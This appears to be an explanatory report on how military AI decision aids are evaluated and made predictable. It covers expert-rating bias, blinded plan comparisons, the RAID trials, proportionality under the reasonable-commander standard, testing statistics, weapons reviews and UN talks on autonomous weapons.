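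### From triage to cyber defence and combat

Cohn and colleagues say their methods could apply to other military decisions, including those under rules of engagement. They haven't tested this, and combat differs from triage in ways that matter for the method. An enemy, unlike a casualty, may change its behaviour to exploit the decision-maker's habits. Commanders also invent their own options, while a probe offers a fixed list.

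A person's tendencies may also vary with the task. A medic who runs through gunfire to reach a casualty might be very cautious when responsible for a whole company. In the river-crossing order, the commander has to decide how many losses to accept to take the far bank. Affiliation focus measures which patients a medic treats first, so it is little help with that decision. Researchers would need new probes in which officers trade losses against time, ground and the state of the bridge.

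The programme has begun to expand beyond triage. It supported *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), and DARPA said in 2025 that it had just added cyber defence and was exploring more systematically how far the approach generalises. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes cybersecurity as the programme's second phase, where decisions have to balance confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping systems running).

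After an attacker breaks into a server, for example, a defender could disconnect it to protect its data, but troops would lose the service it provides. Leaving it connected would give the attacker more time to steal or alter the data. Two competent defenders might choose differently, as two medics might.

McVay and colleagues list cyber defence as future research. Cyber defence has an active opponent, so success there would be better evidence than success in triage that the approach would work in combat. But the attributes may need to change again, and the triage results can't establish that the approach will work in cyber defence.

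### The Chinese "virtual commander"

A Chinese project reportedly has a similar aim. *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, a South China Morning Post article by Chen, describes a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University in Shijiazhuang. It is supposed to mirror a human commander's experience, thought patterns and personality, including weaknesses. China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, and the college confines the program to a laboratory.

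The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* describes the program as having supreme command authority, but only in large-scale computer wargames. Repeated coverage isn't independent confirmation. BGR (2024), for example, attributes its account to the South China Morning Post.

The claim that the commander has an adjustable personality is unverified and needs particular caution. A program that copies one officer doesn't necessarily let its operators change the traits it copied. To test the copy, researchers would have to compare its decisions with the officer's in situations that weren't used to build it. To test adjustability, they would have to change a trait, such as willingness to take risks, and check that the program's decisions changed as intended. No published independent evaluation is known to have done either.

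Defense One (2025) describes another Chinese wargaming system, War Skull, whose second generation appeared in 2020 and uses modular strategies to adapt to different opponents. Its performance in real combat is uncertain, partly because complex scenarios can produce unpredictable behaviour. The virtual commander has also been reported only in wargames. Even a faithful copy of an officer that reproduced the officer's weaknesses would command no better than the officer.

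## How the reasonableness of machine decisions is judged

People who review a machine's decision usually ask whether it worked, whether experts find it sound, whether it follows doctrine, and whether it is lawful. A decision can meet some of these criteria and not others, as these invented decisions at the river crossing show.

| Decision | Did it work? | Do experts find it sound? | Does it follow doctrine? | Is it lawful? |
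|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout the ford and cross under smoke, but a dam bursts upstream | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rush the bridge without scouting, and find the defenders asleep | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attack at the textbook place and time, where the enemy is waiting | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send scouts across in an ambulance marked with a red cross | Yes | Yes, on tactics alone | No | No |

Each question needs its own evidence. A simulator can show whether a plan tends to work, and running the battle many times averages out luck, such as whether a sentry is asleep, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator. A reviewer can compare a plan with a manual, but an expert often has to decide whether a departure from the manual was justified. The legal test is what the commander expected when ordering the attack, so the outcome doesn't determine whether the attack was lawful. Studies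 of whether people will delegate to an algorithm measure trust, which isn't evidence on any of the four questions.

### Expert ratings

The usual check on simulated soldiers and commanders is face validation, in which experts watch the model and say whether its behaviour looks reasonable. This works even when a decision has no single right answer, and it can catch faults that don't show up in a score, such as a squad walking down the middle of a street and surviving by luck. However, the verdict may depend on the expert.

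Goerger, Darken and McGinnis (2004), in *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, studied how officers judge the behaviour of simulated soldiers. At Fort Benning in Georgia, they recruited 182 infantry lieutenants and captains with experience of urban warfare. The officers watched simulated soldiers carry out two attacks and a defence in a computer model of the base's training village. The researchers told some officers that they were watching a record of real soldiers and others that it was a simulation. Each officer had 159 items to rate, on forms adapted from the Army's checklists for real platoons and squads. Some used a five-point scale, some a seven-point scale, and some pass or fail.

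The researchers looked for four kinds of bias:

- **Confirmation bias:** the officer's overall verdict didn't follow from the officer's own detailed ratings (55 officers, or 30 per cent).
- **Anchoring bias:** the officer gave the same verdict on more than 90 per cent of later items, even after the quality of the behaviour changed (30 officers, or 16 per cent).
- **Performance bias:** the officer gave no definite answer to at least a fifth of the items (23 officers, or 13 per cent).
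- **Contrast bias:** the officer became noticeably harsher or more lenient partway through (5 officers, or 3 per cent).

Ninety-seven officers (53 per cent) showed at least one of these. The officers' ratings were inconsistent with each other on 50 of the 159 items.

The rating form also changed the verdict. The researchers converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where a score below 0.5 was a fail and about 0.67 or more meant that the behaviour was valid. For the soldiers' individual skills, the two groups that used pass-or-fail forms gave average scores of 0.92 and 0.82. The two groups that used one of the numerical scales gave 0.48 and 0.62, although everyone had watched the same soldiers. Part of the gap may be arithmetic. If every officer thinks the soldiers only just pass, a pass-or-fail form gives a perfect score, while a numerical scale gives about two-thirds.

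When the researchers removed the 97 officers, the average for individual skills rose from 0.68 to 0.80, and ratings moved closer to the researchers' answer key. Goerger and colleagues conclude that controlling bias makes expert ratings more accurate and consistent. But some of what they count as bias could be good judgement. One officer answered only 16 items because he felt the simulation didn't show enough to judge the rest. Discarding such officers removes the people most likely to object when there is too little evidence.

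An overall verdict can also reasonably differ from the average of its parts. A squad that shoots a civilian should fail even if it does everything else correctly. Goerger and colleagues partly allow for this by proposing that raters give some items more weight. They also recommend describing what each point on the scale means, holding practice sessions, and using software to warn raters when their answers conflict. In his doctoral dissertation, *Validating computational human behavior models* (2004), Goerger also concludes that the right scale can reduce the effects of bias.

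The officers were rating drills for which the Army has written standards. Doctrine leaves more of a commander's decisions to judgement, so agreement on those could easily be lower.

### Blinded comparison

Reviewers may mark a plan down or trust it too much because a computer made it. A blinded comparison prevents this by hiding who or what produced each plan.

*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of CADET, a US Army planning tool. A commander supplies a sketch and a short statement of a plan, and CADET expands them into a schedule of up to 500 tasks, with routes, timings and expected losses. The researchers took five scenarios from Army exercises and the schedules human staff had drawn up for them. CADET produced its own schedules from the same sketches, and a retired officer then changed or deleted 2 to 3 per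 cent of CADET's entries.

The researchers prepared each schedule in two versions, one that looked handmade and one that looked computer-made. They added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to make CADET's work look human. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four packages without knowing their origin, and no judge saw the same scenario twice.

CADET's schedules averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the human staff's averaged 4.4. The judges showed no bias against schedules that looked computer-made. A CADET schedule took about 0.4 person-hours. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016), which reports the same experiment, estimates that the staff's version took about 16.

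Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET is far faster without loss of quality. The speed difference is convincing, but the test was too small to establish equal quality. The judges completed only 36 reviews, and their grades varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If half the reviews covered CADET's work, the true difference could plausibly range from 1.5 points in the staff's favour to about 1 point in CADET's. The judges also graded the schedules only on paper, and no one tested them in battle.

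This test resembles the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine passes if an evaluator can't distinguish its conversation from a person's. But the CADET judges graded quality and didn't have to guess the author. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that people sometimes behave unintelligently, and that some intelligent behaviour, such as doing complicated sums quickly and correctly, is inhuman. The difference between the tests matters because a planning tool that had to pass as human would do better if it made a few common human mistakes.

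### The RAID trials

DARPA's Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making programme (RAID), which ran from 2004 to 2008, tested software against a thinking enemy. The software predicted what enemy fighters in a city would do next and suggested how to respond. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005 that compared the software with human staff.

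In each simulated battle, a commander led 18 four-person teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 three-person insurgent teams. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents and could use any tactics they liked. The commander fought each battle twice, once with RAID and once with a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts. The organisers left several days between the two runs and varied which kind of support came first. They didn't tell the insurgent players which kind the commander had, and the players said afterwards that they couldn't work it out.

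The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs. If RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would win at least 11 pairs by chance about a quarter of the time. In the second experiment, of nine pairs, the average scores were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. The statistical significance was 81 per cent, below the 95 per cent researchers usually require.

RAID's predictions provide stronger evidence than the battle scores do. Its errors in predicting enemy locations were, on average, half as large as the staff's, and it recognised demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. RAID detected four of the insurgents' nine feints and the staff detected three, but that difference is too small to mean much.

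Two features of the trials limit what the battle scores can show. Both sides knew where everyone was, as in chess, so RAID didn't have to find hidden fighters. Commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so that the scores would reflect the software. The trials therefore didn't test whether officers could recognise bad advice.

Later trials hid most of the enemy. At the start, the commander had information on only about a fifth to a quarter of the insurgents. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, explain why they still used human staff as the standard. An obvious test would require the system's error to stay below a fixed limit often enough:

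P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ

S is the true situation, S′ is the system's estimate, δ is the largest acceptable error, and θ is the lowest acceptable probability. But the error also depends on how well the enemy hides and how good the scouts' reports are. The same software could pass against a clumsy enemy and fail against a skilled one. Kott and Milks therefore compared it with the staff's estimate, S″, made from the same kind of information:

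P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

Error was measured by drawing a circle around each estimated position and enlarging the circles until they contained half the insurgents' actual positions. Sixty per cent of RAID's estimates had a radius of 76 metres or less, while 60 per cent of the staff's had a radius of 115 metres or less. About 34 per cent of RAID's estimates were within 50 metres, compared with about 10 per cent of the staff's.

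The way the researchers collected the data may have exaggerated RAID's apparently substantial lead. The log recorded RAID's estimates of enemy locations every minute, while the staff produced new estimates about every 15 minutes and had to enter them on a form. Some of the staff's error may therefore have come from older information. The measure also ignores the half of the enemy that an estimate locates worst, which could include the team waiting in ambush. Kott and Milks acknowledge that requiring the circles to contain 60 per cent of the enemy instead of half could significantly change the conclusions.

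Comparing software with human staff doesn't show whether either is accurate enough. If the staff's estimate of an enemy team's position is off by 200 metres and the software's is off by 150, the software is more accurate, but a shot based on either estimate would probably miss. The Army later tried RAID in an exercise with real soldiers and vehicles, but Kott and Milks give no accuracy figures for that exercise.

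### Proportionality and the reasonable commander

Predictions of enemy movement can eventually be checked against where the enemy went, but there is no comparable record of correct answers for judgements about proportionality. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian property that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage anticipated.

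The rule concerns expected harm and anticipated advantage, so a decision is judged by what could be expected when it was made. Suppose a commander fires at enemy engineers on the bridge after scouts report that the village is empty, and the shot kills a family that had returned unseen. The deaths alone don't make the attack disproportionate. An attack that the commander expected to kill 30 villagers for a trivial gain would be unlawful even if everyone happened to survive.

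Lawyers assess such decisions with the reasonable commander standard. According to *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), this means considering what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions. The assessment must be reasonable, in good faith and based on what the commander knew at the time. Two reasonable commanders can reach different decisions under this standard.

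Even what counts as a military advantage isn't always obvious. At an International Committee of the Red Cross meeting on proportionality, experts devoted a session to how the safety of an attacker's own troops affects the proportionality test. If their safety counts as part of the advantage, a strike that spares them a dangerous assault can justify more civilian harm.

Experts also disagree about how much harm is excessive. *Unreliable protection*, by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, tested whether experts reach similar judgements, respond to relevant facts and resist bias. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. They answered questions about acceptable civilian harm in two wartime scenarios.

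The experts disagreed on how many civilian deaths were acceptable, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer than American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the researchers had hoped experts would help them find a number for converting military value into permitted deaths, but "they couldn't". A later article, *In Bello Proportionality* (de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022), explores the philosophical implications of this disagreement.

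The proportionality rule is hard to encode because a program needs a threshold, and one taken from American officers would differ from one taken from Israeli officers. An average of the two could misrepresent both groups. These results come from only two scenarios, so they can't show how much experts disagree about proportionality in general.

If competent commanders would accept anywhere from 2 to 20 civilian deaths for the same target, a program that accepts 19 falls within the human range. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes from the experts' disagreement that proportionality should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. Even if reviewers disagree about how many deaths are acceptable, they can check whether someone verified the target, looked for civilians and considered another weapon, though a force can follow every step carefully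 and still accept far too much harm.

### Decision-support software and the commander's judgement

Dorsey argues that decision-support software puts the reasonable commander standard under strain even when a person makes the final decision. She accepts that such tools can improve awareness of a situation and sometimes help protect civilians, but she is concerned that they turn a legal and moral judgement into a calculation.

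Dorsey's main example predates current AI. Some forces use a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which is the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. The cut-off is a policy on who must approve a strike, and meeting it doesn't make the strike lawful. With a cut-off of ten, a strike expected to kill eight civilians might be proportionate if it destroys a missile battery and clearly excessive if it kills one lookout. Dorsey worries that commanders will approve whatever falls under the number, and that software will produce such numbers much faster.

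She describes several ways in which this could weaken a commander's judgement:

- **Automation bias:** the commander trusts the software too readily and misses its errors.
- **Anchoring:** the commander stays too close to the software's first estimate when new information arrives.
- **Cognitive offloading:** the commander leaves difficult parts of the assessment to the software, assuming that it has considered everything relevant.
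- **Deskilling:** after following recommendations for a long time, the commander becomes less able to judge without them.

Suppose software estimates that a strike will kill four civilians, and a bus with 20 passengers then stops beside the target. A commander anchored on the first estimate might raise it only to six or eight. The software's speed adds to the risk, because if it produces hundreds of targets in a day, staff may have too little time to verify them and may skip verification.

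The case for using software starts from the fact that proportionality involves both questions of fact and judgements of value. The questions of fact include how far a blast will reach, which walls will collapse, and how many people are usually in a building at dawn. Software can often calculate the answers faster and more consistently than an officer with a map. How much the attack would help the operation is partly a forecast and partly a value judgement, and whether the harm is excessive is a value judgement. On this view, software can estimate damage while a person makes the value judgements. Kwik and colleagues' framework similarly separates estimates of harm and advantage from the legal tests that use them.

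This argument is strongest for damage estimation, where a poor estimate can kill people the commander never meant to put at risk. A commander who guesses instead of using a reliable blast calculation would be hard to call reasonable. Dorsey's objection is strongest against systems that present a ranked list of targets or a single verdict, because such systems can settle the value judgement before the commander sees it.

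She overstates some of software's limits when she says that deterministic data processing leaves no room for uncertainty, deception or incomplete intelligence. RAID worked with incomplete information and detected some feints, though only in a simulator. But handling uncertainty about the enemy's position doesn't determine how many deaths a bridge is worth.

Dorsey's account of bias also relies on general research and reports from recent wars, and doesn't measure how often the software changes a commander's decision. An experiment could measure this by having officers assess the same strikes with no software estimate, a correct one or a deliberately wrong one. If the wrong estimates changed their decisions even when the briefing contained enough evidence to correct them, that would support her concern. The experiment could also test whether officers are influenced less if they write down their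 own estimate before seeing the software's.

### Whether a machine can be a reasonable commander

Reviewers could run a limited test of a machine's output by comparing its choices with those of competent commanders given the same information. If the machine repeatedly chose attacks that no competent commander would accept, a force would have good grounds to reject it.

The legal standard covers the machine's output and also whether someone made an honest assessment and can answer for it. A machine can't act in good faith or stand trial, and Dorsey stresses that people remain responsible for complying with the law. The more useful legal question is therefore whether a commander was reasonable to rely on the machine for a particular attack.

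Whether a commander's reliance on an autonomous system was reasonable would depend on what the commander knew about it, such as how it had performed in tests, whether the tests resembled the current conditions, and whether there was time to check its output. Suppose a targeting system works well in dry weather but often confuses trucks with buses in heavy rain. A commander who knows this and still relies on it in a storm acts unreasonably, even if it identifies the truck correctly. If nobody could have known about the fault, the commander's reliance may have been reasonable even though the system made a terrible mistake. The force and the developers might still have to answer for inadequate testing.

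When a system chooses its own targets after launch, the commander has to judge before launch whether the harm would be excessive. The commander can't assess each attack, only the range of attacks the system might make in the area and period in which it will operate. A commander who can't say roughly what that range is has little basis for the judgement.

The standard also depends on what information was available to the commander, which can be unclear when a machine holds most of it. A drone's camera might record children entering a building 20 seconds before a strike, while the commander's screen shows only a red outline and a confidence figure. If only the information on the screen counted legally, a force could appear more reasonable by showing its commanders less information.

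### What testing can establish

Suppose reviewers have agreed on what counts as a failure, and a system completes 300 test runs without one. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a system fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance that it completes 300 test runs without failure is (1 − p)^300. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.01, and lower when p is higher. Testers who see no failures in 300 runs can therefore say, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. At that rate, the system could still fail about ten times in 1,000 uses. The upper limit after n runs without failure is roughly 3 divided by n, so reducing it to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without failure.

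The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they miss half, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent after 300 apparently clean runs. Disagreement like that among the Fort Benning officers therefore affects testing too, because testers can't count failures reliably if experts can't agree on what a failure is.

It is hard to make test runs independent. If testers replay one battle 300 times and the system always responds to the opening in the same way, they learn much less than they would from 300 different battles. They would need to vary the terrain, weather, forces and enemy tactics.

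The limit holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Suppose a system never fails in clear weather but always fails in fog, and 5 per cent of its missions take place in fog. No number of tests in clear weather would reveal the real failure rate of 5 per cent. An enemy makes this problem worse by looking for the conditions in which the system fails.

Learned command agents are also difficult to judge because small changes to their inputs can lead to much worse decisions, even when the change would mean little to an officer, such as a slightly different report of a unit's position. Testers can vary the inputs deliberately, but they can't cover every combination.

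### Wrong or merely new

Reviewers can find a tactic unreasonable because it is wrong or because they haven't seen it before. Some judges strongly disliked CADET's schedules for being longer and more detailed than usual. Their comments suggest they thought staff officers had wasted time on the detail. That would be a fair criticism of officers who had spent hours on it, but CADET took less than two minutes. The unfamiliar detail might still have been a fault if it made the plan harder to read.

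Reviewers would often be right to reject strange plans, and one impressive test result is seldom enough to justify accepting one. Suppose only one in 20 of a system's odd-looking plans is a real discovery and the rest are mistakes. Reviewers who reject them all are right 95 per cent of the time, but they learn nothing from its discoveries. If they use a test that passes 90 per cent of discoveries and 10 per cent of mistakes, only about a third of the plans that pass are discoveries, because there were so many more mistakes to begin with. If they add a second, independent test that is equally good, about 81 per cent of the plans that pass both are discoveries.

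For example, a planner at the river crossing might fire most of its smoke shells at an empty stretch of bank and leave the real crossing exposed. Experts would probably call this a waste, but it could be a clever deception if the smoke draws the defenders to the wrong place.

Reviewers could investigate in several steps:

1. Replay the battle without the smoke. If the result stays the same, the smoke contributed nothing.
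2. Change the wind, visibility and weapon performance. If small changes remove the advantage, the plan may rely on a flaw in the simulator or on unusual luck.
3. Replace the computer-controlled enemy with experienced players. If they ignore the smoke, the planner may only have found a weakness in the enemy software.
4. Tell the players about the tactic and let them prepare for it. If it still works sometimes, it may be useful more than once.
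5. Try it in an exercise with real troops, who may get lost in the smoke or arrive late.

The feigned retreat that Basak and colleagues' agent learned in StarCraft II might fail the third step, because it relied on how the game's software chose targets. The head-on gun attacks in DARPA's simulated dogfights might pass the first four steps but fail the last, because real aircraft can collide.

Reviewers should also record their opinion of a plan before they see its result, since a win can make a reckless plan look good. If they change their minds afterwards, they should be able to say which of their assumptions the battle disproved. For example, a reviewer who expected defenders to ignore the smoke has reason to reconsider if the defenders followed it in battle after battle. But a victory is no reason to drop an objection that the smoke would drift into a hospital.

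## Why a force's own side needs predictable behaviour

A sound tactic can endanger the force that uses it if others on the same side don't expect it. For example, if a planning program covers an empty stretch of river bank with smoke to deceive the defenders just as a neighbouring company starts to land there, the deception may work, but the company's boats may collide in the smoke. Predictability is how well the people responsible for a system can foresee what it will do in the conditions where it is used. It matters even when experts would approve of each decision on its own.

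### Predicting a system and understanding it

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability from understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can make sense of why it acts as it does.

A system can be predictable without being understood, or the reverse. A handler can predict that a trained dog will sit beside explosives without knowing how the dog recognises the smell. A drone with the single rule "attack any vehicle that drives onto the bridge" is easy to understand, but nobody can predict what it will attack without knowing who will drive there.

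For a commander in a hurry, predictability is usually more useful than an understanding of how the system works. Understanding becomes important when conditions change, because a system that performed well over farmland may not do so over a city. An engineer who knows that a drone recognises trucks partly by their shadows will expect trouble on an overcast day, which no one could foresee from its success rate alone. Holland Michel therefore asks what level of each is appropriate for a given use.

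### Why a consistent system can still surprise its users

Holland Michel also distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability means that the system consistently performs a task as well as it did in testing. Operational predictability is how well people can foresee its behaviour on a particular mission, which also depends on the environment, the enemy and the mission's length.

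Suppose a drone consistently recognises 98 of every 100 trucks in tests over many months, so its technical predictability is high. If a commander sends it to attack military trucks across a river, the number of attacks still depends on how many trucks come, whether fog hides them, and whether the enemy parks them beside a village school. The drone could work perfectly and still do something the commander did not foresee.

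Long missions make this worse. A road that scouts found empty at 03:00 may be full of farmers by 06:00. The area the drone could be in also grows quickly. At 60 kilometres per hour, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its launch point after ten minutes, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour, the circle covers about 11,300 square kilometres, 36 times as much.

A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input, but it can still be hard to predict because users seldom know the exact input in advance. For example, a drone programmed to turn back when the wind exceeds 12 metres per second will continue at 11.9 and turn back at 12.1. No weather forecast is precise enough for the commander to know which will happen.

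A system may also have too many possible inputs for anyone to check. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in more than a million ways. A tester who checked one combination per second, day and night, would need 12 days. With 30 facts, it would take 34 years.

Deterministic programs can also surprise people when they react to each other. Suppose one drone moves closer to its partner to share a camera view, while the partner moves away to avoid a collision. The first could chase the second out of the area, although neither is programmed to leave.

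A trained neural network can be deterministic in the same sense and still respond badly to inputs unlike its training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) links poor or biased data to "unpredictable and potentially harmful outcomes".

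### Rare departures over many decisions

Even a small rate of unexpected decisions adds up over a mission. If each decision departs from what people expect with probability p, and the departures are independent, the chance of at least one in n decisions is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent and a mission involves 200 decisions, the chance of at least one surprise is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. An officer who checks one decision at random will almost always see what they expected, yet the average mission contains two surprises. To cut the chance of any surprise to 10 per cent, engineers would have to reduce the rate to about one decision in 1,900, or the commander could keep the 1 per cent rate and limit the mission to ten decisions.

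Most surprises may be harmless, such as a drone circling left instead of right. If only one surprise in 50 is serious, the chance of at least one serious surprise in 200 decisions falls to about 4 per cent.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because departures often share a cause. Suppose the system behaves as expected on 99 missions, then departs from expectation in all 200 decisions on the hundredth because of fog. The average rate is still 1 per cent, but all the departures fall in one mission, which would be far worse than a mission with two isolated departures. If 50 drones ran the same software in the same fog, all 50 might go wrong together. Human subordinates also surprise their commanders, but 50 lieutenants are less likely to make the same unexpected mistake at the same time.

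### The commander and the units nearby

Different people need to foresee different things. A commander has to answer for the effects of an attack, so he or she most needs to foresee what the system might hit, where, until when and with how much harm, and needs less to foresee its exact route.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that because the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit, it is harder to comply with the law protecting civilians.

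How much foresight a person needs also depends on their role. Someone who approves every attack can look at each target first, but a supervisor who only monitors has to recognise a bad attack early enough to stop it. If noticing a problem and pressing the stop button takes eight seconds, the supervisor has to see the attack coming more than eight seconds ahead.

Predictable behaviour matters for current American policy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that includes a passage on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Because the passage is in a chapter about the future, the two descriptions could both be accurate for now.

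Nearby units need to know less about the whole mission but more about the next few minutes. Infantry landing on the far bank have to know when the drone will stop firing there. If the drone is following a plan in which only enemies will be on the bank before 05:00, and the infantry land ten minutes early, the drone may attack them even if its software has no fault.

Such accidents have happened with highly automated weapons. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. In June 2026 Senator Gallego's office asked the Pentagon how its revised rules on autonomous weapons would prevent friendly fire. It also asked whether the department had assessed the risk that adversaries would deliberately cause such incidents to damage American relations with host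 countries.

### Lawyers who review weapons

Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers need to predict the weapon's effects in its intended use, often years before anyone knows which battlefield it will be used on.

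Reviewers can judge a rifle largely from tests of its range and accuracy. For an autonomous weapon, they also need to know how it selects targets, what the test conditions were, and what it does outside them. Reviewers who approve a drone for hunting radar sets at sea have learned little about how it would behave near an airport.

New software or a new enemy tactic can make a review out of date. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an order in September 2026 to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. Under the order, lawyers should complete reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the required information. Once reviewers have checked a system's safety for a particular use, the services can't order another check unless a "material change" has added to the risk.

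This rule saves work when two services would otherwise run identical tests. Its safety depends on what counts as a material change. If the enemy starts flying drones that look like airliners on radar, the weapon and its documented use case stay the same, but the old test results no longer predict how the weapon will behave.

Monitoring after deployment could reveal such changes, but it isn't guaranteed. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, so the sample is small, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

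### Rivals who read behaviour as a signal

A force sometimes wants a rival to be able to predict its behaviour too. If a patrol boat turns away at a disputed boundary, the rival will probably conclude that someone ordered restraint. It may wrongly conclude the same about an uncrewed boat that turned away because its program misjudged the waves.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a study by the American research organisation RAND, observes that deterrence has largely involved people trying to understand other people. With autonomous systems, people must also interpret machines, and machines must interpret people and other machines.

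RAND explored the problem in a wargame. Its players represented states in a near-future crisis in East Asia, where autonomous systems were already common. They chose how much autonomy to give their forces, partly to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended.

An autonomy setting is a poor signal if a rival can't see it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons fielded as semi-autonomous can also run autonomously. A rival may be unable to tell the two modes apart until the weapon fires.

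RAND's wargame helps to show how escalation could happen, but not how likely it is. RAND had no matching game without autonomous systems, so the study can't rule out that crews under the same pressure would have escalated too. People also have to decide how the machines behave in such a game, and their assumptions can shape the result. Wong and colleagues present the study as exploratory and recommend wargaming further scenarios at the operational and strategic levels.

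The crisis games in *Algorithmic Stability*, by the Washington research centre CSIS, had a stronger design. In early 2023, CSIS recruited players with at least ten years of national security experience and ran the games as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The trial can isolate the effect of uncertainty about a rival's AI, but it doesn't test how autonomous weapons behave. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players, and argue that the source of these players' escalation is still unknown.

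### Raising predictability and what it costs

Commanders can make a system more predictable without changing how it chooses between targets. They can narrow the conditions in which it operates, practise with it, and set in advance what it does when something goes wrong, though each measure reduces flexibility.

| Measure | What people can foresee better | Possible cost at the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
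| Limit on area | Where the drone can attack | An enemy gun escapes by driving over the boundary |
| Limit on time | How much can change after launch | The drone leaves before a delayed crossing begins |
| Limit on target type | What the drone can attack | It ignores explosives on a civilian barge |
| Rehearsal | How it reacts in situations that troops have practised | Preparation takes hours and may alert the enemy |
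| Fallback behaviour | What it does after losing contact or leaving its permitted conditions | An enemy can trigger the fallback by jamming the radio |

The limits on area and time depend on each other. Suppose scouts see an enemy gun, and the drone needs eight minutes to reach it. If the gun moves at 30 kilometres per hour, it could be 4 kilometres away by then. A square box 5 kilometres across, centred on the sighting, might no longer contain it. A box 8 kilometres across would contain it, but its area is 64 square kilometres instead of 25, and it might include the village. A faster drone would allow a smaller box.

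A boundary also doesn't let the commander predict what the drone will do inside it. If the village is inside the boundary, the commander doesn't know whether the drone will attack it, only that the drone can't attack the next village, which is outside. Target limits can help, provided that the drone recognises the permitted targets reliably.

Rehearsal improves both the system and people's predictions of what it will do. Infantry who practise with a drone learn how close it flies and how quickly it responds to a stop signal. But they may become overconfident if every rehearsal takes place in good weather against an opponent who follows the script.

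A drone's fallback for lost contact is useful to nearby units only if they know about it. If the drone returns to base, its route may cross the path of friendly helicopters. If it lands at once, the enemy might capture it. The best choice can change during a mission, but a fallback that changes too often is hard for everyone else to remember.

Tight limits on the drone suit the minutes when troops are landing, because even a small surprise could kill them. Once the troops hold the bank, the commander may accept less predictability so that the drone can pursue retreating guns. Some randomness in routes or timing may also be acceptable if every possible choice stays within limits that friendly units know.

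### The UN talks

No treaty yet sets a specific standard of predictability for autonomous weapons. States have discussed rules for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the convention's group of governmental experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A commander would use largely the same limits to make a weapon predictable.

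The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. By then, the experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but hadn't settled whether it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so states agreed on "develop".

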